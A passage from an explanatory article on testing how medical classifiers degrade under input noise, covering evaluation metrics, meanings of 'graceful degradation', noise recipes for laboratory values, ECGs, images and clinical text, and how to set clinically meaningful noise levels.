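# Testing how a medical classifier degrades under input noise, and what a claim of graceful degradation should have to show

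## What a noise test of a medical classifier measures

In a noise test, an investigator adds a controlled amount of error to the data a trained clinical prediction model receives, leaves the patients' true diagnoses unchanged, and records how much worse the model performs. The added error simulates problems in ordinary practice, such as a laboratory getting slightly different values when it runs the same blood sample twice, an electrode slipping, or a patient moving during a scan. Papers and product files often describe the result as "graceful degradation", but that phrase has at least three meanings, and a model can satisfy one while failing the other two.

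### From inputs to a decision

A medical classifier converts data about a patient, such as laboratory values, an electrocardiogram, an image or text from the record, into a single number called the score. The score is often an estimated probability that the patient has a disease. Clinicians then compare it with a decision threshold. Patients whose score reaches the threshold count as positive and are recalled, tested further or treated.

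In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied the ADNEX model to 894 women. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The study used a threshold of 10%, at or above which surgeons would choose a more extensive operation.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
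| Score of 10% or more | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) |
| Score below 10% | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) |
| Total | 434 | 460 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as positive, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies as negative, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both figures depend on the threshold as much as on the model. A higher threshold would spare more women an unnecessary operation but miss more cancers.

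The 10% threshold is a medical judgement that surgeons should accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. Net benefit, a measure of clinical usefulness, incorporates this ratio. It is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives, with the false positives weighted by t/(1−t), where t is the threshold. For ADNEX the weight is 1/9, and the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44.

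The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. ADNEX reached 0.91. Since the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, a model can have a high AUC and still be unfit for use. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

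That division would destroy calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have cancer. ADNEX somewhat underestimated the risk in this group, where the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the paper, recommends that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group. Noise tests often report much less, sometimes only a single figure for the AUC or for accuracy (the share of all patients the model classifies correctly).

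### The basic test

*Transfer learning with Bayesian optimization for colorectal cancer histopathology classification* uses one of the simplest versions of the test. The investigators rescaled the pixels of their test images to lie between 0 and 1. They then added Gaussian noise, a random number drawn for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero, and clipped any result outside that range. They ran the trained models on the resulting images at five noise levels, with standard deviations of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and compared the output with the true labels. Plotting a performance measure against the noise level gives the degradation curve.

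The model and the threshold stay fixed at every noise level. Retraining the model at each level would instead show how well it can learn from noisy data. Because the noise is random, a curve based on one draw per level is unreliable. *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson's disease* reports 50 repetitions at each level for a score that tracks how patients walk, with noise ranging from 5% to 50% of each feature's standard deviation.

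A typical result comes from *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026), which includes a test of predicting death from records in MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. The new method's AUC was 0.923 on the original data, 0.893 when the noise had a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, and 0.825 at three tenths. A competing model scored 0.869 and 0.801 at the two noisy levels. The paper describes the new method's lead as widening under high noise, but on these figures the lead did not widen between the two noise levels.

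A noise test measures how strongly a model's output depends on the particular inputs that the investigator disturbs, so a flat curve may simply mean that the model makes little use of those inputs. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of 30-day mortality in intensive care, adding Gaussian noise to the electrocardiogram measurements left the AUC within 0.0005 of its original value, and so did removing those measurements altogether. The model was relying almost entirely on other parts of the patient record.

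### What counts as input noise

Input noise is one of several problems studied under the name of robustness. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted the literature into eight concepts. Four arise in the data: perturbed inputs, missing values, noisy labels, and imbalanced classes. Two arise in model development: the choice of features, and the way developers specify and train the model. The last two arise when a hospital validates or uses the model: a shift to new patients or settings, and deliberate (adversarial) attack.

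In a review of 274 records, input perturbation was the most frequent robustness concept, with 142 of 526 entries (27%). Each entry is a combination of medical specialty, model type, data type and robustness concept, so one paper can count several times. Input perturbation here includes random noise, but also rotated images, changes of brightness, file compression and outlying values.

Input noise is easy to confuse with several related concepts. Label noise is error in the diagnoses used to train the model, as when expert readers disagree about an X-ray, and it can occur even when the inputs are perfect. Missing data differs from input noise in that a value is absent rather than wrong. Input noise is also unintentional, unlike an adversarial attack, which deliberately alters the input to change the prediction. Imbalanced data, feature selection and model specification mostly concern how developers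 build the model.

Population shift is the hardest effect to separate from input noise, because both lower a model's performance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) treats changes in patients and changes in measurement as separate reasons why a model performs differently in a new hospital. It cites a validation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank even with accurate measurements. A noise test removes this ambiguity by using the same patients at every noise level.

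The same paper warns that measurements taken under a stricter protocol than the one used for the training data can make a model perform worse, because developers fitted it to data that already contained a certain amount of error. Zero on the horizontal axis of a degradation curve therefore means "no added noise", and the inputs there still contain whatever error the clinic's instruments and staff introduced.

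### Three meanings of graceful degradation

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from the engineering of dependable computers, where the original concern was broken parts. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) proposes that designers write a family of specifications for a program, ordered by the constraints that hold. The program must meet the strictest specification when all the constraints hold, and a weaker specification when one fails. The designer therefore describes the degraded behaviour in advance.

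Later engineering usage kept that element of planning. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes cars that stop less important applications so that the important ones keep running. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, has a similar term, *fail-soft* (2015), for the property of shutting down affected functions gradually and in order of priority. Neural-network research uses "graceful degradation" more loosely. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015), it means that a network has low sensitivity to faults instead of failing completely. The paper adds that people commonly confuse tolerance of internal faults with robustness to noisy inputs. A noise test breaks nothing inside the model, so a medical paper that applies the term to such a test is already some way from its original meaning.

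Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, applied the idea of graceful degradation to machine learning, where it means managing the drop in performance when data differ from the training data. Dymond also held that models' errors are less of a problem than the confidence with which they make them, and that a model should register when it is uncertain. These two separate demands, along with a third from safety engineering, are the three meanings of graceful degradation now in use.

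In a **gradual decline**, average performance falls smoothly as noise rises. *From one to twelve* reports a clear case in a network that reconstructs a full 12-lead electrocardiogram from a single lead. The average correlation between reconstructed and true signals was 0.673 on clean input and 0.611 when the noise was as powerful as the signal, and the paper concludes that performance "degrades gracefully rather than catastrophically". An average correlation does not show whether a cardiologist reading the noisier reconstructions would miss more heart attacks. A smooth decline can also be large. *Development and Prospective Validation of Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Metric* reports a "gradual degradation" in which accuracy dropped by about 27% at noise of one standard deviation.

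**Bounded harm** means that the errors that hurt patients stay below a stated limit, up to a stated noise level. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) similarly defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It calls a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that their harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service. An average can hide a breach of such a limit. In *Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes*, adding up to 20% noise to glucose-sensor readings reduced AUC by less than 0.12 for seven of the eight predicted events, but by 0.216 for the eighth, very high blood glucose during exercise. The paper calls the degradation "generally moderate", which is a fair description of the eight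 events together but of little use to a patient at risk of the eighth.

In a **safe fallback**, the system detects that its input is poor and moves to a safe state: it asks for a new scan, refers the patient to a clinician, or declines to give a result. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning to the user, from unsignalled ones. The appropriate safe state depends on the use, according to a note to Electropedia's entry for *fail-safe* (2015). In *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensors for self-driving vehicles, Viktor (2026) asks for more than preserved average accuracy. The system must also detect the degradation, work out which functions are affected, judge whether the remaining evidence is enough for the task, and adapt. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views* makes similar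 recommendations for heart ultrasound, including checks of image quality and warnings when a prediction is less reliable.

Evidence suggests that current medical models do not, unaided, signal when poor input has made their answers unreliable. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, found that accuracy collapsed as image quality fell, while the models' confidence stayed high. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review of AI for acute heart disease, describes many failures of electrocardiogram classifiers as "silent" (engineers would say "unsignalled") because a confident wrong answer on a recording full of artefacts looks like any other answer.

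An invented case shows how much the meanings can differ. Suppose a classifier reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and blur tends to hide small tumours. On sharp images, the model misses 5 cancers and raises 135 false alarms, so it classifies 860 patients correctly. At three rising levels of blur, it classifies 850, 840 and 830 correctly. Accuracy falls gradually, by one percentage point at each step. But missed cancers rise from 5 to 12, then 21, then 32, while false alarms hardly change. Sensitivity drops from 95% to 68%, but accuracy falls by only three percentage points because nine in ten patients don't have cancer.

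If the hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate at most 10 missed cancers, the model would exceed that limit at the first step. If the software also gives a verdict for every scan, however blurred, the clinic gets no warning. The model then meets the standard for gradual decline but not for bounded harm or safe fallback. By contrast, a system that refuses every scan beyond a certain level of blur has an abrupt drop in the number of patients it can serve, but it might still be the safer of the two.

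### The running example

The effect of noise is easier to follow in an example simple enough to calculate by hand. In this example, a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in patients with and without the disease. The mean score is 0 in patients without the disease and 1.812 in patients with it.

The AUC is the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one. The sick patient's score minus the healthy patient's is normal with mean 1.812 and standard deviation √2, since the variances of the two scores add. This difference is above zero with probability Φ(1.812/√2) = Φ(1.281) = 0.90, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

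The decision threshold, 0.168, is 1.644 standard deviations below the mean of the patients with the disease, so sensitivity is Φ(1.644), or 95%. It is only 0.168 standard deviations above the mean of the patients without the disease, so specificity is Φ(0.168), or about 57%. Of 1,000 patients with the disease, the classifier detects 950 and misses 50. Of 1,000 without it, the classifier clears about 567 and sends about 433 for unnecessary tests.

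Anyone who knows how common the disease is can convert these scores to probabilities. A score of s multiplies the odds of disease by exp(1.812s − 1.642). At the threshold that factor is about 0.26, so if one patient in ten has the disease, a patient at the threshold has a risk of about 2.8%. A clinic that acts at so low a risk accepts roughly 34 false positives per true positive among patients at the threshold, which makes sense if the disease is dangerous and the follow-up test is cheap and harmless.

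Real scores seldom form two equal bell curves. ADNEX has nearly the same AUC and sensitivity as the invented classifier, but its specificity is 64%. Its predicted probabilities were mostly very low for benign tumours and much more spread out for malignant ones.

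## Choosing the kind of noise and where to add it

The kind of noise determines which failures a test can reveal. A blood analyser, a loose electrode and excessive compression of an X-ray produce errors with different patterns, and a model that tolerates one pattern may fail on another of the same size. A good test imitates errors that occur when people or instruments record the data and adds them at the step where they arise.

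### Laboratory values and other tabular data

Five ways of adding noise cover most numerical errors in a patient's record. In the table, x is the recorded value of one feature, such as the sodium level, and x′ is the noisy value that the model receives.

| Error | Recipe | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x′ = x + e, where e is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s·σ (σ is the feature's standard deviation across patients) | General imprecision |
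| Proportional | x′ = x + e, where e has standard deviation c·x | Laboratory error that grows with the value |
| Constant bias | x′ = x + b, with the same b for every patient | A miscalibrated instrument |
| Replacement | With probability p, x′ is a random value from the feature's distribution | A spurious reading |
| Correlated | One cause changes several features, for example x′ = (1 − m)x for all of them | A diluted blood sample |

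The additive method scales the noise to each feature because units differ, so an error of 5 is enormous for potassium but trivial for a platelet count. Chuah, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers*, applied it to classifiers that detect autism from blood metabolites, using samples from 159 children. They raised the noise level s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and generated 1,000 noisy copies of the data at each level. *FlagGAM* (2026) uses a variant that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5σ to only a random fraction of the numerical entries. Both versions are weak because σ measures how much patients differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how precisely a laboratory measures any one of them.

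Laboratories usually state their precision as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the value. In *Everything is Varied* (2022), Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues added proportional noise to routine blood results to test models that diagnose COVID-19 from them. They set the size of the noise from two coefficients, one for the instrument and one for the patient's own fluctuation over time. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3% and 4% give 5%. At 5%, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for a result of 200 and 2 for a result of 40.

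Unlike random error, bias shifts every patient's score in the same direction. Suppose a miscalibrated analyser lowers every score in the running example by 0.3. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.90, but the classifier now misses about 90 of 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 50. Now suppose the inputs have random errors instead, which add noise with standard deviation τ to each score. This score noise widens the spread of scores in each group from 1 to √(1 + τ²), and the AUC becomes Φ(1.281/√(1 + τ²)). With τ = 0.3, the AUC falls to 0.89, but the classifier misses only 58 patients. Chuah and colleagues used Gaussian noise to represent systematic errors such as instrument drift, but a separate random draw for each patient cannot reproduce a shift shared by a whole batch.

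Replacement noise destroys information faster than Gaussian noise. In the autism study, replacement noise lowered accuracy roughly linearly from above 90% to chance (50%), by about 4 percentage points for each 10% of values replaced. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy less. Chuah and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the corrupted data at every noise level, so these figures don't show how a fixed model degrades.

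All of these recipes except the last usually treat features as independent, which Campagner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, when a nurse draws blood close to an intravenous line, because fluid from the drip dilutes the sample and every count falls together. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) estimated that this had happened in about 2% of the inpatient blood counts at two US institutions that had an earlier and a later result for comparison. In the median contaminated sample, 13% to 14% of the volume was drip fluid. At 13%, a true haemoglobin of 8.0 g/dL reads as 6.96, just below the 7 g/dL at which doctors commonly transfuse. The investigators simulated the error by multiplying all counts by the same factor, and confirmed the recipe by diluting real specimens.

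Adding independent noise to each feature could make a model look either too robust or too fragile to an error that affects several features together, such as dilution of a sample. If a score adds up five features with equal weights, independent errors of one unit each partly cancel and give a total error of √5, or about 2.2 units, while a shared error of one unit gives a total of 5. But if the model uses the ratio of two counts, dilution cancels out and independent errors do not. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), a protocol for testing language models used as judges, addresses this problem by adding Gaussian noise under two covariance structures to see whether the direction of the errors matters as well as their size.

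Gaussian noise makes no sense for categorical fields. A patient's sex, coded as 0 or 1, cannot become 0.3, and rounding the result would turn the noise into an arbitrary rate of wrong entries. FlagGAM and Noise-Response Calibration therefore leave such fields unchanged. As a result, a model that relies mainly on categorical fields will seem robust because the test barely changes its inputs. The realistic error in a yes/no field is a wrong entry, which an investigator can imitate by switching entries with a stated probability. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* reports such a test on health-record data, with both random and non-random errors. More noise always lowered the AUC, and errors in minor variables also contributed to the loss.

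Noise can also produce impossible values, such as a negative concentration. Chuah and colleagues set negative values to zero, and *Stability of Differential Stochastic Variational Inequalities with History-Dependent Responses and Transfer Learning* (2026) clips features to their permitted ranges. Clipping adds a bias when many values lie near the limit. If a true value is half a standard deviation of the noise above zero, 31% of the noisy values will be negative, and setting them to zero raises the average from 0.5 to 0.70 standard deviations. Proportional noise largely avoids this, because with a coefficient of variation of 10%, a noisy value would have to fall ten standard deviations below its mean to reach zero.

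### Electrocardiograms

For signals, investigators usually state the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(S/N)

S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise, where power is the average squared amplitude. The signal has about 250 times the power of the noise at 24 dB, the same power at 0 dB, and a quarter of the power at −6 dB. Each 6 dB drop doubles the amplitude of the noise. Decibels also work for tabular data. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* uses noise at 0.1 and 0.3 times the signal's standard deviation, which corresponds to 20 dB and about 10.5 dB.

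Two ECG studies can report the same SNR and mean different amounts of noise. Most of an ECG trace is nearly flat, interrupted by the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract. Average power over the whole trace therefore rises with heart rate, even though the beats are no easier to see. PhysioNet's *nst*, a program from a public archive of physiological recordings, avoids this by taking S from the height of the QRS complex, as the square of its peak-to-peak amplitude divided by 8. It measures N over one-second pieces of the noise recording, which reduces the weight of slow drift. It then multiplies the noise by a gain a:

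a = √(S / (N × 10^(SNR/10)))

With a QRS height of 1.6 mV, S is 0.32. If the noise recording has a typical amplitude of 0.2 mV, N is 0.04. The gain is then 1.4 for an SNR of 6 dB and 5.6 for −6 dB.

The standard source of realistic noise is PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, which is based on a method that Moody, Muldrow and Mark published in 1984. Physically active volunteers wore ordinary ECG recorders, with electrodes placed on their limbs where the heartbeat did not show up in the signal. The three half-hour recordings contain mainly baseline wander (slow drift as the person or the leads move), muscle activity, and electrode motion (jolts as an electrode shifts on the skin).

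The database also contains 12 noisy ECGs. Its creators made them by adding electrode-motion noise at 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB to two clean half-hour recordings, numbers 118 and 119 in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. The first five minutes are clean, and after that two noisy minutes alternate with two clean ones, which shows how quickly a program recovers. The correct label for every beat is known from the clean original, even where the noisy trace is unreadable. The set covers only two patients and one of the three kinds of noise, but an investigator can mix any clean ECG with any of the noise recordings. According to PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, the EC38 standard requires manufacturers to report performance on these records but sets no minimum.

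The same guide acknowledges that some noise is not additive and that the recorded noise may differ from what clinics encounter. An electrode that falls off, for example, removes the signal instead of adding to it. The guide states that most of the troublesome noise is additive and that the recordings closely resemble noise in ordinary portable ECGs. This reasonably defends the method for most noise, but a lost electrode needs its own test.

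Electrode motion is the hardest of the three because it can look like an ectopic beat, an extra heartbeat that arises in the wrong place. It also occupies the same frequencies as real beats. Mohd Apandi, Ikeura and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Noisy Electrocardiogram Signal on Heartbeat Detection Performance*, added each kind of noise to a clean recording and ran three programs that locate heartbeats. These are the results for one of them, the Hamilton algorithm, at −12 dB:

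| Noise | Main frequencies | Real beats found | Detections that were real beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline wander | Below 1 Hz | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Muscle activity | 20 to 1,000 Hz | 86.9% | 65.2% |
| Electrode motion | 1 to 15 Hz | 67.9% | 44.1% |

The SNR is the same in every row, but with electrode motion more than half of the detected beats were false. This part of the study used one patient's recording, so the exact percentages matter less than their order.

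White noise, the usual computer-generated alternative, has equal power at all frequencies, and most of it is easy to filter out. In a recording with 360 samples per second, it extends from 0 to 180 Hz. An ideal filter that passes only 5 to 15 Hz, a common band for finding QRS complexes, keeps one eighteenth of the noise power, which improves the SNR by about 12.6 dB if the QRS complex passes intact. If electrode-motion noise were spread evenly from 1 to 15 Hz, the same filter would keep 10/14 of its power and improve the SNR by only 1.5 dB. Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*, used both white noise and all three MIT-BIH recordings, at SNRs from 15 down to 0 dB. Using both is better, because white noise is easy to control and reproduce but poorly represents the noise from an electrode that shifts on the skin.

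### Images

The simplest method for images is to add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, as in the colorectal cancer test described earlier. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) added such noise to chest X-rays, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

A scanner's noise depends on how it forms images. A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body along many rays and counts the photons that emerge. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) simulates the randomness of that count by drawing N from a Poisson distribution with mean I₀e^(−p), where I₀ is the number of photons entering along a ray and p is the body's total attenuation along it. The noisy attenuation is then −ln(N/I₀), with N set to 1 if no photon arrives.

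The relative error of such a count is about 1/√N. With I₀ at 100,000, the value in that study, a ray through air has an error of 0.3%. Where p = 3, only about 5,000 photons arrive and the error is 1.4%. Halving the dose multiplies both errors by √2. Software then reconstructs the image from all the rays, so an error in one ray affects every pixel along its path. Noise added independently to each pixel doesn't reproduce the larger error in rays that lose more photons, or the errors shared by pixels along a ray.

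Applying Poisson noise to a finished image does not reproduce the physical noise of a scan. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, did this to brain scans of stroke patients, replacing each pixel value I with a Poisson draw of mean λI, divided by λ. They warn that λ is a unitless setting, unrelated to a measured photon count or dose. Citing such a test in a product file as evidence for low-dose scanning would overstate what was tested.

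*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) chooses corruptions to suit each type of image. The benchmark covers 12 datasets and 9 imaging modalities, with five levels of severity for each corruption. Breast ultrasound images receive speckle, the grain that scattered sound waves produce. Chest X-rays receive four kinds of pixel noise, along with blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Microscope slides receive air bubbles and stain deposits but no pixel noise. Every dataset also includes JPEG compression and pixelation.

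Five networks trained on clean images were all less accurate on corrupted ones, as measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Averaged over the datasets, balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer and from 79.8% to 59.4% for DenseNet121. The published breakdown by type of corruption divides each network's error by that of an older network, AlexNet, so it can show which network is most accurate on blurred images, but not whether blur does more damage than noise.

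In a second MedMNIST-C experiment, Di Salvo and colleagues trained another network on corrupted images and measured its AUC on the corrupted test sets. Training on the same corruptions as the test raised the average AUC by 9.2 points, from 84.1 on a 100-point scale. The gain was 4.0 points when they left the tested category of corruption out of the training. A developer who trains on one kind of noise should therefore test on other kinds too.

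*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture Radiographs* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of corruptions on a single task. The scaphoid is a small wrist bone whose fractures are easy to miss. The test set had 640 X-rays, 46% of them with a fracture, and the study used 44 versions of it, including the clean original. The table shows results at the harshest level of several corruptions, with counts calculated from the published rates.

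| Change to the image | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
| Gaussian blur, width 3 pixels | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 6 of 255 levels | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
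| Screenshot from an image viewer | 78.1% | 35 | 105 |
| Colour noise, standard deviation 6 | 82.2% | 37 | 77 |

Shrinking or blurring the images reduced accuracy most, but enhancing their contrast was the most dangerous to patients. It raised the number of missed fractures from 26 to 136, although accuracy was about the same as with grey noise. Some image viewers enhance contrast to help human readers, so this failure could occur in a clinic even when the equipment is working correctly.

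The study also shows that images of equal quality, by a standard measure, can differ in how hard they are to classify. Blur of width 2.5 and grey noise of standard deviation 4 both gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel-by-pixel difference from the original, of about 36 dB, but accuracy was 72.5% with the blur and 84.2% with the noise. Lin and colleagues suggest that blur removes the edges and textures that reveal a fracture.

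Colour noise, which has no physical basis in an X-ray, reduced accuracy less than grey noise of the same standard deviation. This is probably because the model receives three identical copies of the X-ray as colour channels, and independent noise in the three partly cancels. Averaged over the channels, colour noise of standard deviation 5 has a standard deviation of 2.9 grey levels, and accuracy under it (85.5%) was close to accuracy under grey noise of standard deviation 3 (86.9%). An investigator who used the default colour setting of an image library would have overestimated the model's robustness.

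### Text

Text has no natural equivalent of a standard deviation, so researchers alter a stated percentage of the characters or words. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested three kinds of noise. Typing errors affected 10%, 30% or 50% of characters ("dicsharge" for "discharge"). Homophones, words that sound alike, replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of words ("decease" for "disease"). Redaction deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of words. A GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT (a smaller model trained on medical text) judged the sentiment of tweets and classified medical abstracts by disease. The GPT model and Llama also answered questions about clinical notes.

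The headline result is that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 scenarios. The 270 scenarios come from only 72 experiments, however, because the study counts each one three or four times, once for every performance measure. Counting each experiment once gives a similar proportion, 40 of 72, and also separates the three recipes:

| Recipe | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
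|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Redaction did the most harm, which is unsurprising because a reader can often guess a misspelt word but not a deleted one. Strictly speaking, redaction is missing data rather than input noise, so a report should present results for redaction separately from those for typing errors.

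Some of the improvements are less encouraging than they seem. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labeled "digestive system disease". The model classified it as a neoplasm, which counted as a mistake. When noise altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the "correct" label, so its score rose because it had lost the most important fact in the text.

### Where the noise enters

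Most medical models receive data that other software has already filtered, cropped, converted into features or normalised. Each of these steps can shrink noise, amplify it or change its pattern. Testers should therefore add noise where it arises in practice and pass the noisy data through every later step.

Suppose the ECG classifier in the running example first applies the ideal 5 to 15 Hz filter described above, and an investigator adds white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 mV. If the noise is added before the filter, only one eighteenth of its power passes through, so the model receives noise of 0.1 × √(1/18), or 0.024 mV. If it is added after the filter, the model receives the full 0.1 mV. Suppose also that 0.1 mV at the model's input produces score noise of τ = 1, and that τ decreases in proportion to the input noise.

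| | Noise reaching the model | Score noise τ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Added before the filter | 0.024 mV | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Added after the filter | 0.1 mV | 1 | 0.82 |

The last two rows use the same model, patients and stated noise level, but AUC appears to fall by about 0.01 in one and 0.08 in the other. Only the middle row shows what would happen in the clinic. The difference would be even larger with baseline wander, because the filter removes nearly all of that noise.

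Adding noise late can also make a model look more robust than it is, because the earlier steps still get clean input. Ashhad and colleagues added noise to individual heartbeats, so they assumed that other software had already found every beat correctly. That probably made little difference in their range of 15 to 0 dB, because two of the three beat-finding programs that Mohd Apandi and colleagues tested handled electrode motion noise until the SNR fell below 0 dB. At lower SNRs, errors in finding the beats could matter more than errors in classifying them.

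The same issue arises with images. Shrinking a picture tenfold in each direction averages 100 pixels into one and cuts independent pixel noise to a tenth. In 2024, Chuah and colleagues added noise to chest X-rays that were already only 28 pixels wide. The same noise at the detector would have had far less effect. In the scaphoid study, the investigators added blur and pixel noise after cropping the image to the bone, but shrank the X-ray or took the screenshot before cropping. The screenshot result, unlike the blur result, therefore includes any errors by the software that locates the bone.

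The test should also include any preprocessing meant to remove noise, because it can worsen the classifier's performance. Ghosal and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an existing stroke classifier. Average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks the scans, ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 across the noise settings without the network and from 0.51 to 0.80 with it. The test set had only 10 patients and the classifier's training history was lost, so the cause is unclear.

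In tabular data, noise should enter before the software calculates any derived features. If a model uses weight and body-mass index, an error in weight must change both. The 2022 autism study correctly added noise before standardisation, the step that subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. When the model is fixed, the mean and standard deviation must also stay at their training values. If the software recalculates them from the noisy test set, a constant bias shifts the mean by the same amount as each patient's value, so the subtraction removes it. The model would then appear perfectly robust to a miscalibrated instrument that could cause harm in the clinic.

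Sometimes only the processed data are available. If the processing was a linear filter, the investigator can pass the noise through the same filter and add it to the processed data, which gives the same result as adding the noise before filtering. This doesn't work for beat detection, cropping or clipping, where the effect of the noise depends on the signal.

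## Setting noise levels that mean something clinically

Many noise tests set their levels as fractions of each feature's standard deviation across patients, typically from 0.1 to 1, and apply the same fraction to every feature. Chuah and colleagues used this range in the autism study, and the FlagGAM test used 0.5. The method is convenient because it needs no medical knowledge, but that also means the same level can be trivial for one measurement and unrealistically large for another.

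In an invented but realistic dataset, patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and their systolic blood pressures have a standard deviation of 18 mmHg. Noise of 0.5 standard deviations would typically change a recorded age of 60 to about 52 or 68, but hospitals calculate age from a date of birth and hardly ever get it wrong by even a year. The same noise level would typically change a blood pressure reading by about 9 mmHg, and a single reading can easily differ from a patient's usual pressure by that much on an ordinary day. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations would change the reading by about 1.8 mmHg, which is too small for a nurse to notice.

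A noise level set in standard deviations also depends on which patients are in the dataset. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, varies much more among a kidney clinic's patients than among a family doctor's. Half a standard deviation might be 0.6 mg/dL in the first group and 0.1 mg/dL in the second, even if the same laboratory analysed all the samples. Two papers could therefore both report robustness to "0.5 SD" when one tested errors six times as large as the other.

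### How much a laboratory result really varies

A better starting point is the variation in a single patient's results, which has two main parts. Analytical variation is the scatter a laboratory gets when it measures the same sample repeatedly. Within-person biological variation is the fluctuation of the true level around a person's usual value while their health is stable. Laboratories usually express both as a coefficient of variation.

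Most laboratories already have the figure for analytical variation, because they regularly measure control samples to check their instruments. Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, recommend calculating it from about six months of these results, which is long enough to include changes of reagent, calibrator and staff. They also recommend using control samples with values near the limits doctors use to make decisions. For biological variation, investigators can use published databases.

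Laboratories often quote an uncertainty that is twice the standard deviation. Ćelap and colleagues give an example of an HbA1c result (a measure of long-term blood glucose) of 48 mmol/mol ± 3%. The ±3% is a 95% range, so the standard deviation is 1.5%, or 0.72 mmol/mol. An investigator who set the standard deviation of the noise to 3% would simulate a laboratory twice as imprecise as the real one.

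An analytical performance specification is a numerical limit on the error a laboratory test may have and still be fit for its purpose. A conference in Milan in 2014 agreed on three models for setting such limits:

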